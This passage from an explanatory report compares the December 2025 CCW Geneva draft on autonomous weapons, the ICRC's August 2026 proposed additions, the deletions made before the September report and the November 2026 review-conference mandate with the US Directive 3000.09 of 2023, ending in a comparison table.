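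- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Operate it under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.

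The draft's measures cover the right subjects but leave much open. They contain no figures and no test for deciding when a search is too long, so Brimstone's search of about a minute and a nine-hour search by Harpy could both count as limited.

The "and/or" is a more serious problem because it could allow a weapon that nobody can call back to comply by destroying itself when its search ends. The newer Harpy, which can crash in a chosen place if it finds no target, would seem to meet this requirement. That mechanism would not protect civilians who came near a radar during the search.

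"Military objects" is also vague, because the law of war uses the term "military objectives". "Military objects" could mean only equipment made for armed forces, or it could also include a civilian lorry while soldiers are using it.

The limit on changes to mission parameters is more useful, especially for learned profiles. If a weapon lowered its own match threshold and so matched many more civilian vehicles, it would be hard to deny that the change was significant.

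Governments also disagree about what a human assessment of legal obligations involves. In the Lieber Institute article on the June version, Sari distinguishes a duty to answer for the assessment from a duty to carry it out personally. He accepts only the first reading, because he thinks the second would rule out every autonomous weapon. The ICRC's approach is closer to the second.

Under the draft, states should also prepare by testing the weapons in realistic simulations, making sure that commanders and operators understand the weapons' limits, and reducing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. All three measures would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, but the draft would probably not have covered that shot, because the crew ordered an attack on a specific track.

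### Two additions from the ICRC

In den Bosch circulated a draft of the group's final report in July 2026. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, calls the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. It urges governments to keep the definition, the bans, the measures on human control and the requirement that weapons be adequately predictable and reliable. It also proposes wording for two additions.

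The ICRC's first proposal would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons with a target profile that represents people, or that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact". The Mine Ban Treaty uses the same phrase but covers only mines "designed to" explode in that way, while the ICRC's ban would cover weapons "designed or used" to work that way. It would therefore apply to a gun sold for use against vehicles if the buyer set it to fire at anyone who approached.

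Besides unlawful attacks in war, the ICRC fears that such weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The second addition would restrict the weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC says that earlier drafts contained this limit and cites the December draft, although that draft uses only the looser term "military objects". Under the ICRC's wording, nobody could send a weapon to search for civilian lorries that an army had requisitioned.

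Neither addition would protect people living next to a military radar. In its position paper, the ICRC also calls for keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, but it did not propose wording for that in its August paper.

### What the last session took out

The chair issued a revised draft on 3 September. A transcript of that day's meeting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his explanation of the main changes, which did not include either of the ICRC's additions. He had also removed a paragraph in the December draft against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of war. He said that some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had.

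Most of the delegations that spoke first were willing to accept the result. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk.

More deletions followed. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten much of the text on the final day, in a closed meeting to which each side brought about ten lawyers. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up. A Xinhua summary of the report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), lists three deletions: the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, consideration of ethics, and human review of AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions the last of these.

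The third deletion may be narrower than it sounds. No autonomous weapon could meet a rule that a person must review every target before the strike. The December draft had no such rule. Its nearest equivalent was the human assessment of legal obligations, and the newspaper may have been describing a version of that.

Losing the words "predictable" and "reliable" is a clearer setback for the ICRC, which had asked governments to keep both. These words would have required designers and armies to show that a weapon behaved as expected.

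The group adopted its report by consensus that night. Presenting it a week later, in den Bosch said it still included a definition, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures for exercising them, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The limit on changing mission parameters also seems to have stayed in the draft until at least the final evening, when Türkiye said it did not understand the relevant paragraph to rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised.

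Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted to base a treaty on the report, because after ten years of talks all the parties had at least agreed on something.

### The November conference

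Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. In November, during the convention's Review Conference, it published a new count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

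Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol to the convention. Most governments at the conference agreed with them that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. At the preparatory meeting in September, it had said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide its form. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, had also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. China supported developing rules further within the convention, by consensus.

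Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. As the conference ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, supporters gave up one element of the proposal after another to try to win over Russia and the United States.

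At about 2 a.m. the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This was no longer a commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Both were gone by 3.30. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

According to Jurist, the expert group has a mandate to do this in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

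The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the states that removed "predictable" and "reliable" in September can block those words again and can refuse to make the final text binding.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside this convention. Governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions that way, and Russia and the United States joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the ICRC's bans, but those two countries would probably not join it either.

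### Which US directive is in force

The revised Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls it the first major update since 2012, when he led the working group that drafted the original.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. Xinhua's summary of the Washington Post report says the government had not published a new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one. Several of its provisions resemble those that American diplomats helped to remove in Geneva. The US government may be willing to follow a policy it can change by itself but unwilling to accept the same words as an international standard, or the deletions may indicate what the new directive will leave out.

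The US directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgement does not require manual control. With a naval gun that defends against missiles, a person might exercise judgement by deciding when to switch the gun on. With a drone that searches for radars, they might do so by choosing the search area and checking what else is there.

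This flexibility lets one rule work for very different weapons. It also makes the rule hard to break, because the directive specifies no decision that a person must always make.

### Staying within the commander's intentions

The US directive also requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time that the commander and operator intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version of the directive applies the same rule to the intended area.

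Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for one hour. If it has found nothing by then, it must end the mission or request instructions from the operator. If jamming has cut the link, it can only end the mission. The December draft in Geneva calls for limits on time and area but does not specify what the weapon must do when it reaches them.

However, the commander's intention determines how strict the limit is. A nine-hour search would comply if the commander intended it to last that long, even if civilians were likely to arrive after two hours. The directive separately requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, which might forbid that search.

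The department must also retest a weapon if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. This requirement would make it difficult to field a weapon that changed its own target profile in flight.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must normally approve autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces field them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

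The review approves a weapon rather than a particular attack. Of the three kinds of authorisation, it is closest to authorising a type of target. The commander who later activates the weapon still has to judge whether it suits the place and time.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people.
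- Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as electronic jamming.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that the definition behind the first exemption covers "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, much as 1A does. An uncrewed aircraft or vehicle carrying such a weapon qualifies only if the weapon also will not start selecting new targets by itself when the craft loses communications. An attack drone that switched from following a pilot's chosen target to searching for its own when jamming began would therefore need senior review.

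The second exemption covers Phalanx, and could also cover a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode. But in 2003 Patriot's profile also matched friendly aircraft, and an aircraft is an object even with people inside it. The exemption therefore does not reliably separate weapons that endanger people from those that do not.

An American version of Harpy would need senior review, because it would be searching for radars to attack, not defending a base against incoming weapons. A sentry gun that fired at people by itself would also need senior review. The directive does not ban target profiles of people, so the officials could approve the gun. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review of the weapon.

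The table compares the three sets of demands. The Geneva column gives the December 2025 draft, before the group weakened it.

| | Geneva draft | ICRC's requests, August 2026 | US directive, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | A binding treaty | An internal order, which the government can change |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | Military objectives by nature | No general restriction by type |
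| Profiles of people | No specific ban | Banned | Allowed, normally after senior review |
| Area and duration | States should limit both | Keep the July draft's measures on control | Whatever the commander and operator intend |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Keep the July draft's requirement | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Keep the July draft's measures on control | New tests if the operating state changes |
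| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation and/or a self-destruction or similar mechanism | Keep the July draft's measures on control | Stop or seek operator input if the weapon cannot stay within the intended limits |
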